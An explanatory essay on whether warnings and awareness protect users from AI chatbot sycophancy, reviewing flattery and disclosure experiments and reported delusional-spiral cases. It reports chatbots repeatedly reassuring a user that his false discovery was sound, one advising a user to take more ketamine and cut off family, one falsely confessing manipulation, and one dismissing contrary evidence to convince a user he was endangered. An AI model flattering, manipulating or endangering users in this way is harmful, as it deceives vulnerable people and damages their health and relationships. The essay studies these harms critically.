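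Later experiments have given mixed results. In *Effects of Team-Based Computer Interaction*, Johnson and Gardner (2005) summarize one they had run with Wiles. Flattery made experienced computer users feel better and rate the computer's performance more highly, but it did neither for inexperienced users. Most people in an informal survey had expected the opposite because they thought experienced users would see the computer as a mere tool. Experience with a technology evidently doesn't always protect people from its flattery, though a pattern found in only one subgroup needs to be replicated.

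Miura and Nittono repeated the animal game with Japanese students and told them that the computer's comments were random. One group got mostly flattering comments, another got mostly critical ones, and a third got none. The researchers excluded ten people who had given extreme answers, which left 50 in the analysis.

| Average | Flattering | Critical | No comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling calm and relaxed, 3 to 12 | 8.6 | 7.3 | 7.3 |
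| Computer's friendliness, 1 to 7 | 4.6 | 3.7 | 4.6 |
| Own performance, 1 to 10 | 4.5 | 3.5 | 4.2 |
| Further animals they offered to enter data for | 4.7 | 5.4 | 3.6 |

Flattery made people calmer, but they liked the flattering computer no more than the silent one. They did not differ significantly in how they rated their own performance or how much extra work they offered to do. A researcher who compared only the flattering and critical computers would have found a large gap in friendliness and might have credited the flattery, although the criticism caused it. The *Science* experiments on personal conflicts may have a milder form of the same problem.

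This experiment also shows how hard it is to make people believe a disclosure. The researchers had told everyone that the comments were random, but when asked how far the comments reflected their performance, participants gave an average of 4.9 out of 10. Many of them apparently half believed the praise. If so, flattery may sometimes still work after a disclosure because people don't believe the disclosure, rather than because they believe it and feel pleased anyway.

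In other experiments, flattery made people wary. *Flattery may get computers somewhere, sometimes* (Hazel, 2008) reproduces the summary of a trivia-game study by Eun-Ju Lee, in which players knew the computer might give wrong answers. Flattery improved opinions of the computer only among women and only when it appeared as text with a cartoon character. It also made players more suspicious of the computer's feedback and less likely to follow its suggestions. In Miura and Nittono's similar quiz with 72 students, some participants found the compliments hard to believe or annoying. Participants changed their answers at the flattering computer's suggestion an average of 1.2 times out of 7, compared with 2.1 for the computer that made no comments, but the difference was not significant.

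In both quizzes, though, the computer was meant to talk players out of an answer they had chosen, so suspicion helped them keep their existing opinion, as the warnings did in Orchinik and Rand's experiments.

### A department store's compliments

The best-known experiments on flattery that people see through are by Elaine Chan and Jaideep Sengupta of the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (HKUST). Participants read a department store leaflet that complimented their fashion sense (HKUST, 2010). The leaflet was impersonal, and the store plainly wanted to sell clothes. Scientific American's *Flattery Will Get You Far* reports that participants overwhelmingly recognized this motive.

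Chan and Sengupta then asked participants for their opinions of the leaflet and the store. Some had only five seconds for each answer, and others had no time limit. Those with the time limit were far more positive, including about the store's sincerity. The researchers used the rushed answers to measure implicit attitudes, which are automatic reactions, and the unrushed ones to measure explicit attitudes, which are opinions people reach by thinking.

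The researchers also looked at which kind of attitude lasts. In a study of 55 students, described in HKUST's *The Business of Emotion*, they measured quick (implicit) and considered responses, then asked about the store again three days later. The implicit attitudes better predicted whether the students expected to shop there or join its club, according to *Scientific American*.

Another experiment offered a choice between a coupon for the flattering store and one for a store whose leaflet had not flattered anyone. The flattering store's coupon was chosen by 54% of those who decided straight away and 80% of those who came back three days later to choose. The 26-point difference is large, but estimates like this are imprecise in small experiments. With 40 people in each group, for example, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 6 to 46 percentage points.

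For a chatbot, nearly all of these measures would correspond to what users think of it and whether they would use it again. Chan and Sengupta did not report that the leaflet changed how participants judged their own taste. Ibrahim and colleagues cite the work as a reason to expect that a warning won't stop sycophancy from shaping behavior. The work supports that expectation for repeated use, but it is much weaker evidence about whether Ruth will go on believing that she was right to leave the wedding.

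The coupon result casts doubt on one apparent success of the sycophancy warnings. People who saw the warnings said they were less likely to use the chatbot again, but the warning was still fresh in their minds. Shoppers who chose immediately were also unenthusiastic about the flattering store. If chatbot users behave like those shoppers, their reluctance could disappear within days. Researchers could test this by giving people free access to the chatbot for a week and counting how often they open it.

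### Why the opinion might change and the feeling remain

Chan and Sengupta explain their results by saying that people hold two attitudes at once. A compliment immediately makes people feel good about whoever gave it. If they then recognize the motive, they form a second, less favorable opinion. The first reaction remains, and either can guide behavior, depending on which comes to mind. People rely on the considered opinion when they have time and a reason to think, but fall back on the pleasant reaction when they act quickly or long after they worked out what was wrong with the compliment.

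On this account, a warning gives people a reason to revise their considered opinion of a chatbot but doesn't change their pleasant reaction to it. If Ruth were asked to rate the chatbot's objectivity, she would remember the banner and give the chatbot a lower rating. But if she were upset late at night and wanted to talk, she would open it again because talking to it had felt good.

A simpler explanation for the coupons is that people may have a single opinion of the store and gradually forget why they had lowered it. Psychologists call this the sleeper effect. A message from a doubtful source can become more persuasive over time as people remember the message better than the reason to doubt it. After three days, participants might have remembered reading about a store with stylish clothes but forgotten that its leaflet was fawning.

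Chan and Sengupta's third experiment gives some support to the idea that people hold two separate attitudes. When participants read that the store had a limited range and high prices, their considered opinions of it became less favorable but their quick ones did not. Forgetting can't explain that, because they had only just learned of the drawbacks. Nor were they answering too carelessly for anything to affect their quick opinions, since another part of the experiment did. But five seconds may be too short for people to take bad news into account, in which case the quick answers would be unfinished opinions and not a separate attitude.

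Under either explanation, a warning should appear when someone is about to use the chatbot or act on its advice, because one shown a week earlier may no longer affect the decision.

Neither explanation fully accounts for the label experiment. Its participants could take as long as they liked to rate their own behavior, and the banner had been on screen throughout the conversation, so they should have been able to correct that rating as they corrected their rating of the chatbot. Perhaps they did not realize that it needed correcting, because being asked how objective the chatbot was reminded them of the warning, but being asked whether they were in the right made them think of the quarrel. An experimenter could test this by reminding half the participants, just before they rate their own behavior, that the chatbot would have supported them whatever they had done.

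In the political experiments by Rathje and colleagues, one-sided facts affected people's views more than validation did. If that holds more generally, the two-attitudes account explains why people keep using a chatbot better than it explains why they change their minds. Someone who stops enjoying the chatbot's praise may still remember its arguments.

Chan and Sengupta blocked the pleasant reaction by having some participants write about a trait they valued in themselves before reading the leaflet. The flattery then had no effect on their quick opinions of the store. It had a stronger effect when participants wrote about something they would like to change in themselves. The researchers concluded that flattery works because people want to think well of themselves, so it works best on those who have just been thinking badly of themselves.

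People who ask a chatbot whether they treated someone unfairly are often in that second position. Ruth would not be asking about the wedding if she felt entirely comfortable about it. Before users discuss a conflict, an app could invite them to spend a few minutes writing about something they value in themselves. Nobody appears to have tested this with a chatbot, and it could backfire. Ruth might become less eager for approval and more able to admit a mistake, or she might start the conversation even surer that someone like her must have been right.

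### Advisers who disclose a conflict of interest

Flattery mostly affects how people feel. Biased advice gives them a specific answer, and they have to decide how far to discount it. Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore studied this in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005). Students estimated the value of coins in jars that they saw only briefly and from a distance, with advice from other students who had examined the jars closely. Some advisers earned more if the estimate was accurate, and others earned more if it was high. Some of the estimators whose advisers wanted high estimates learned this from a disclosure, and the rest did not. These are the approximate averages:

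| | Adviser paid for accuracy | Adviser paid for high estimates, not disclosed | Adviser paid for high estimates, disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | $16 | $20 | $24 |
| Estimate | $14 | $17 | $18 |
| Discount | $2 | $3 | $6 |

The disclosure made estimators more skeptical, doubling their discount from $3 to $6. But the advisers, who knew about the disclosure, raised their suggestions by $4, more than offsetting the extra discount. Estimators earned less when the conflict of interest was disclosed, and advisers earned more.

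The averages suggest that the estimators' discount may have fallen short partly because the advisers exaggerated more, although people usually cite this experiment as proof that disclosure fails because people discount too little. If the advisers had kept to $20, a discount of $6 might have been about right, since it would have brought estimates down to $14, the same as with advisers paid for accuracy. However, $24 is less believable than $20, so some of the larger discount may have been a response to the advice itself.

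The advisers may have exaggerated to offset how much they expected estimators to discount their advice, or because they felt it was acceptable to mislead someone who had been warned. A banner that only the user sees doesn't change the chatbot's answers. But the company behind the chatbot could respond as the advisers did. Once it has warned its users, it may feel less obliged to make the chatbot less agreeable, which could harm users more than the warning helps them. No experiment on sycophancy warnings has examined how companies respond.

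Disclosing a conflict of interest can also make people more likely to follow biased advice. In *The Burden of Disclosure* (2013), Sah, Loewenstein and Cain found that people trusted an adviser less after such a disclosure but felt more pressure to follow the advice, partly because refusing would look like an accusation. The pressure was weaker when people could decide in private or when someone other than the adviser made the disclosure. Users probably worry less about offending a chatbot, and a warning banner comes from outside the conversation, so warnings seem unlikely to backfire in this way. The risk might be higher if the chatbot itself warmly admitted that it tends to flatter.

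*Sales and sincerity* (2008), which examined personal recommendations made for commercial purposes, also found a gap between opinion and compliance. When the researchers reminded people of the norms of friendship rather than sales, people thought the recommender less sincere but were more willing to follow the recommendation. Measuring only perceived sincerity would therefore have led to the wrong conclusion about influence. In a second study, disclosing the recommender's financial motive improved people's opinion of the recommender, but only when they could give the conversation their full attention. A chatbot that talks like a friend may likewise seem less sincere but have more influence.

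### Training that worked

The best evidence that people can learn to resist a tactic that would otherwise persuade them comes from *Dispelling the Illusion of Invulnerability* (2002), by Brad Sagarin, Robert Cialdini and colleagues. They taught students to check whether the authority in an advertisement was a genuine expert on the product or, for instance, an actor dressed as one. After the training, advertisements with fake authorities persuaded students less, and advertisements with genuine ones persuaded them more. The students had learned to tell trustworthy messages from untrustworthy ones, which people have struggled to learn from most of the lessons about chatbots and fake news. In a second experiment, the effect extended to new advertisements, lasted beyond the day of the lesson and appeared outside the laboratory.

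The third experiment tested whether people need to feel personally vulnerable. Some students first said how convincing they found an advertisement. The researchers then pointed out that its expert was fake and that anyone who had found it convincing had been fooled. This produced the strongest resistance. Just telling students they were vulnerable did less, presumably because most thought this applied to other people. Chang (2017), in *A Metacognitive Model of the Effects of Susceptibility to Persuasion Self-Beliefs*, likewise argues that people's beliefs about their own susceptibility can influence how advertising affects them.

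A sycophancy banner resembles the weaker version. A video of a chatbot siding with both parties to a stranger's quarrel would be more vivid, but Ruth could still think her own case was different. A closer equivalent of the stronger version would use her own conversation. After the chatbot told her that leaving the wedding was reasonable, software could describe the quarrel from her brother's side to the same chatbot in a new conversation and show her the answer. If the chatbot said he was right too, she would see that its approval of her didn't mean it had found her brother at fault.

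The demonstration would not always produce a contradiction, since the models in *ELEPHANT* cleared both parties in only about half of disputes. Users who got the same verdict when asking from each side would have better grounds for believing it. The procedure would lower trust mainly where the approval depended on who was asking, while a banner shown in every conversation cannot be that selective.

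Sagarin and colleagues gave students a test they could apply by looking at the advertisement, which was whether the expert's qualifications were relevant. Users can't tell whether a chatbot's approval is flattery just by reading its reply, so they would have to go back and tell it the other person's story to check.

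## People who know about manipulation and are still affected

People often say they knew an app or an advertisement was manipulating them and went along with it anyway. Such remarks may describe three different failures, so they don't necessarily show that education is pointless. Suppose Ruth has read that chatbots flatter their users, and then asks one about leaving her brother's wedding. She might be too upset to notice that the chatbot is flattering her. She might notice, but believe that flattery only works on other people. Or she might notice, suspect that it is working on her, and still feel so relieved that she never calls her brother.

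If Ruth hasn't noticed that the AI's approval is swaying her, a well-timed reminder could help. If she thinks she is immune, she needs evidence that she herself is affected. If she already knows, telling her again is unlikely to help, and she may be better off talking to someone else.

### Recognizing tricks in web design

Bongard-Blanchy, Rossi and colleagues (2021), in *I am Definitely Manipulated, Even When I am Aware of it*, surveyed 406 people in the UK about "dark patterns", website designs that steer users toward choices they would not otherwise make. Participants looked at ten pages for 10 to 40 seconds each and described anything that might influence them. Nine of the pages contained dark patterns, and 59% of participants correctly identified them on at least five pages. The researchers then explained the designs, and participants rated how far they agreed that each was likely to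 influence them, from −2 to 2. Here are five of the nine:

| Design | Recognized it | Expected influence |
|---|---|---|
| Hotel listing that stresses high demand | 84% | +0.39 |
| Button that shames people for declining an offer | 71% | −0.85 |
| Next episode that plays automatically | 49% | +0.72 |
| Account page with hidden options and confusing wording | 16% | +0.36 |
| Single button that bundles several kinds of consent | 14% | +0.36 |

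Most people recognized both the hotel message and the shaming button, but on average they expected to resist only the button. Auto-play had the highest expected influence, even though everyone had read how it worked before rating it. It was also the only one of the nine designs that people found acceptable on average. Knowing how a design works may help less when the design gives people something they want, such as another episode or a chatbot's agreement.

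People who recognized more of the designs expected to resist them modestly better. The researchers' estimate implies that someone who recognized all nine would rate each design's influence about 0.6 points lower than someone who recognized none (interval 0.3 to 0.9). But people who strongly agreed that web design influences them expected more influence from these nine pages. Their awareness may have come from past influence, such as auto-play keeping them up too late watching television, so their answers don't necessarily show that awareness failed to protect them.

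According to the paper's abstract, awareness "does not equip users with the ability to oppose such influence." The survey can't establish that, because it recorded participants' predictions about their behavior, not the behavior itself. People may be better or worse at resisting these designs than they expect.

### Thinking that it happens to other people

The same survey asked people to rate statements about web design's effects on themselves and on people in general, again from −2 to 2. The last column, calculated from the published test results, gives the share who rated the statement higher for people in general than for themselves.

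| Statement | Themselves | People in general | Rated others higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design can influence choices | 1.05 | 1.30 | 24% |
| Manipulative design can cause harm | 0.00 | 0.66 | 43% |
| Worried about this influence | −0.29 | 0.60 | 55% |

People tend to think that media messages influence others more than themselves, which is called the third-person effect. Bryant Paul, Michael Salwen and Michel Dupagne pooled 32 studies of it in *The Third-Person Effect* (2000) and found an average effect of r = 0.50, which is large by the usual conventions. Any one person may be right to feel less susceptible than others, but most people can't be harder to influence than the typical person.

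In the web design survey, however, about 72% of people rated themselves and others as equally open to influence. Their answers for themselves and others differed more on harm and worry, as if they accepted that design affects them but doubted that it would hurt them. One participant wrote, "I know myself well enough to question things and not get manipulated."

People make a related error about their own judgment. In *The Bias Blind Spot* (2002), Emily Pronin, Daniel Lin and Lee Ross found that people considered themselves less prone to a range of biases than the average American. In a follow-up, people who had rated themselves better than average insisted that their ratings were accurate, even after reading how a bias could have affected them. Pronin later argued that when people check themselves for bias, they examine their thoughts, where it is hard to detect, but they judge others by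 their actions. If Ruth searched her mind for signs that the chatbot had swayed her, she would find only reasons for her view, such as that her brother started the quarrel.

### Knowing that AI flatters

Very little research has checked whether people who already know about AI flattery resist it better. Conlon and Schwardmann compared participants who named sycophancy or flattery as a drawback of AI tools with those who didn't, and found no significant difference in the chatbot's effect on their choices.

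The ordinary chatbot in that experiment moved people away from their initial leanings on average, so there was no overall push toward those leanings for aware people to resist. Aware people might still have discounted the arguments supporting their leanings and moved even further away, but there is no clear sign that they did. This doesn't prove that awareness fails, because awareness could have a useful effect even though the difference was not statistically significant.

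Participants who used AI at least weekly did move further from their initial leanings than less frequent users (p = 0.02). They may have learned to discount the agreement and use the counterarguments. Or they may trust AI more and follow whatever it suggests, which would have had the same result in these tasks. Differences in education or in how people make decisions could also explain either finding, since the researchers could not assign people to use AI often or to know about flattery.

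Even well-informed users have to notice sycophancy before they can correct for it. In *Invisible Saboteurs*, 24 novices each debugged two machine learning programs, one with a chatbot that went along with their misconceptions and one with a chatbot that corrected them. When a misconception came up, 47.4% of exchanges with the sycophantic chatbot ended with the novice relying on unhelpful advice, compared with 3% for the other chatbot. The novices also did worse on the task with the sycophantic chatbot. Yet 71% noticed no difference between the two, though with so few participants the true share could be anywhere from about 51% to 85%. On average, participants rated the two chatbots equally helpful and reliable.

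The researchers designed the chatbots to differ in agreement but not in general tone, so participants couldn't identify the sycophantic one by effusive praise. To notice that it was agreeing too much, they would have had to know that they were wrong, and then they would hardly have needed its help. A novice can know about sycophancy in general and still not know which of her ideas about machine learning are mistaken.

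People who notice sycophancy don't always mind it. Chandra and colleagues cite studies in which some users grew skeptical after detecting it, while others accepted or even welcomed it. One user described a chatbot as "manipulating you, just not in a bad way."

### Asking the chatbot for a reality check

Some users have asked a chatbot directly whether they were fooling themselves. The best-documented case is Allan Brooks, a corporate recruiter near Toronto. The New York Times analyzed his chat history in an article reproduced by DT Next as *Chatbots can go into a delusional spiral. Here’s how it happens*. In May 2025, after his son showed him a video about pi, Brooks began discussing mathematics with ChatGPT. Over three weeks and about 300 hours, he came to believe he had discovered a formula that could take down the internet.

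Brooks had doubts from the start. Eight hours after his first question, he asked whether he sounded delusional, and ChatGPT told him he was "not even remotely crazy." He asked for a reality check more than 50 times and got reassurance every time. When he wrote to security experts and almost nobody answered, he asked ChatGPT whether the whole thing had been a hallucination, and it replied that the work was sound.

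Brooks then described the discovery to Google's Gemini, which estimated that the chance of it being real was close to zero, and he stopped believing in it. Gemini was not reliably more candid than ChatGPT, though. When the reporters gave Gemini and Anthropic's Claude excerpts from Brooks's conversation with ChatGPT and had them continue it, both were about as encouraging as ChatGPT had been. Gemini seems to have helped because it received the whole story at once, without weeks of enthusiastic conversation beforehand. Starting a new conversation with ChatGPT may not have the same effect, because it can draw on earlier conversations.

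Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, analyzed Brooks's log with automated classifiers that OpenAI had developed with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Futurism reports that they flagged more than 85% of ChatGPT's messages for "unwavering agreement". TechCrunch reports that he used a sample of 200 messages, so sampling error is only about five points either way, but the classifiers may also make mistakes. If the figure is roughly right, Brooks could learn almost nothing from another reassurance.

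Chandra and colleagues cite Brooks as someone who came to suspect sycophancy and kept spiraling. But according to the New York Times article, he did not know that chatbots in general are sycophantic. He had only his own suspicions and a fine-print warning under every conversation that ChatGPT can make mistakes. He had also used chatbots for a couple of years, for things like recipes and advice during his divorce, and "always felt like it was right." His case is good evidence that doubting a chatbot does little if the person takes those doubts to the same chatbot, but weak evidence on whether a lesson about sycophancy would have protected him.

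Brooks has since sued OpenAI. Tech Justice Law's *Amended Complaint* (2025) alleges that ChatGPT worked as a tool for him for nearly two years and then changed without warning. Fortune (2025) reports that OpenAI called the situations described in this and other lawsuits "incredibly heartbreaking" and said it was reviewing the filings.

A psychiatrist who read hundreds of pages of the log saw "signs of a manic episode with psychotic features," but the man's therapist did not think he was psychotic. If the psychiatrist is right, we may not learn much from the man's experience about people like Ruth who ask for advice on a quarrel.

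Friends did not correct him either, and several got caught up in the idea. His best friend wrote back, "You might be onto something!" People who know about sycophancy might still mislead their friends. In a simulation in Konigsberg's *The Sycophancy Externality* (2026), informed users almost never became deluded but passed on 85% to 95% as much bias as naive users.

Eugene Torres, an accountant, also grew suspicious. While using ChatGPT, he had come to believe he was trapped in a false universe, and on its advice he took more ketamine and cut ties with his family. In *They Asked ChatGPT Questions. The Answers Sent Them Spiraling* (2025), Kashmir Hill of The New York Times reports that when Torres accused ChatGPT of lying, it replied that it had manipulated him but was now reforming, and he believed that too. An agreeable chatbot may make such an honest-sounding confession simply because the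 user has just accused it. Asking a chatbot whether it is being sycophantic is therefore a poor test, whichever answer it gives.

Michigan Public (2026) describes a man named James who was convinced that he had to rescue his chatbot when he came across the article about Brooks. A few paragraphs in, he thought, "Oh my God, this is what happened to me." Unlike a one-line notice, the article gave him a detailed sequence of events to compare with his own. But nobody knows how many people in his position read the same article and didn't recognize themselves in it.

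### What chat logs and reports of harm add

In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) studied the chat logs of 19 users, the same logs that Mehta and colleagues modeled. An AI model sorted 391,562 messages into 28 categories, six of which counted as sycophancy. The paper reports in one place that more than 70% of the chatbot messages were sycophantic, and in another that more than 80% were.

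Both figures are probably too high by the definition of sycophancy used here. One of the six categories covers summaries of what the user has just said, which a candid chatbot might also give. The model also flagged too many messages. In a check of 250 flagged messages from across the categories, a majority of human raters agreed with the label on only 164.

The logs show more about what happened when users had reason to doubt. One user showed the chatbot articles and accounts from people they knew that contradicted its claims about AI sentience. The chatbot dismissed this evidence and persuaded the user that they were in danger because they had discovered something others wanted to suppress. To someone who believes this, further objections look like more suppression.

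Another user told the chatbot that it was "just an AI" and might have lied, but added that a true friend "wouldn't just turn their back after one fight." This is the clearest example in these studies of someone noticing the problem and staying anyway. More information about sycophancy would hardly have helped, because this person stayed out of loyalty. Across the logs, conversations went on for more than twice as long, on average, after a message expressing romantic interest. Attachment may keep people talking, but people who talk for longer may also be more likely to become attached.

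A user's understanding of what a chatbot is can also change over time. For *AI-Induced Delusional Spirals* (2026), Yang, Schoenwald and colleagues interviewed nine people who said they had been through such spirals. Many had started with practical tasks, and several later came to believe that the chatbot was alive or conscious. A lesson that a user accepted in the first week could therefore have little effect by the tenth. The researchers' poster, *Understanding Lived Experiences During Maladaptive Human-Chatbot Interactions* (2026), nevertheless suggests interventions as simple as an AI literacy message. Such a message might reach people before their view of the chatbot changes, but interviews with nine people who had received no such message can't show whether it would work.

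For some people, a warning may come too late. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) analyzed 185 reports of harm and found delusions in 102 of them. In 40.5% of all the reports, people had lost insight, meaning they no longer recognized that something was wrong with their thinking. A warning that relies on users' own judgment is least likely to help them in that state. Family or friends might be easier to reach, if they haven't started to believe the same things.

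The reports also mention chatbots validating the user's beliefs in only 50 of the 102 cases with delusions. That is far below the rate of sycophancy in the chat logs, but the logs contain every message, while someone filling in a survey may leave out what the chatbot said.

### Whom the cases leave out

Journalists don't write about people who read that chatbots flatter users, felt a little suspicious and closed the app. Studies that recruit people because a chatbot harmed them also leave out everyone whom this knowledge protected, so a very useful lesson can look worthless.

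Suppose a chatbot has a million users, and half of them know about sycophancy. Among those who don't, one in 1,000 develops a delusion with the chatbot's encouragement, compared with one in 10,000 among those who do. That makes 500 cases in the uninformed group and 50 in the informed group. A reporter could easily find several of those 50, and each could truthfully say that knowing about sycophancy had not protected them. Yet in this example, knowing about it cut the risk by 90%.

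Researchers could look for such a benefit by comparing people who suffered harm with people who did not. Chandra and colleagues report that the Human Line Project, a support organization, had documented almost 300 cases of delusional spiraling. Researchers could ask those people whether they had known about sycophancy before their trouble began, and ask the same of users of similar age who had spent as many hours with a chatbot. If about the same share of both groups had known, awareness would probably offer little protection. In the example, only 9% of the people with delusions had known, compared with 50% of all users.

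Such a comparison would be cheap, but its results would be hard to interpret. After a crisis, people may misremember what they knew before it. Those who had read about sycophancy might also have already been more cautious, or had more friends to talk to. And the comparison would cover only severe harm, so it could not show whether knowing about flattery makes Ruth any more likely to call her brother.
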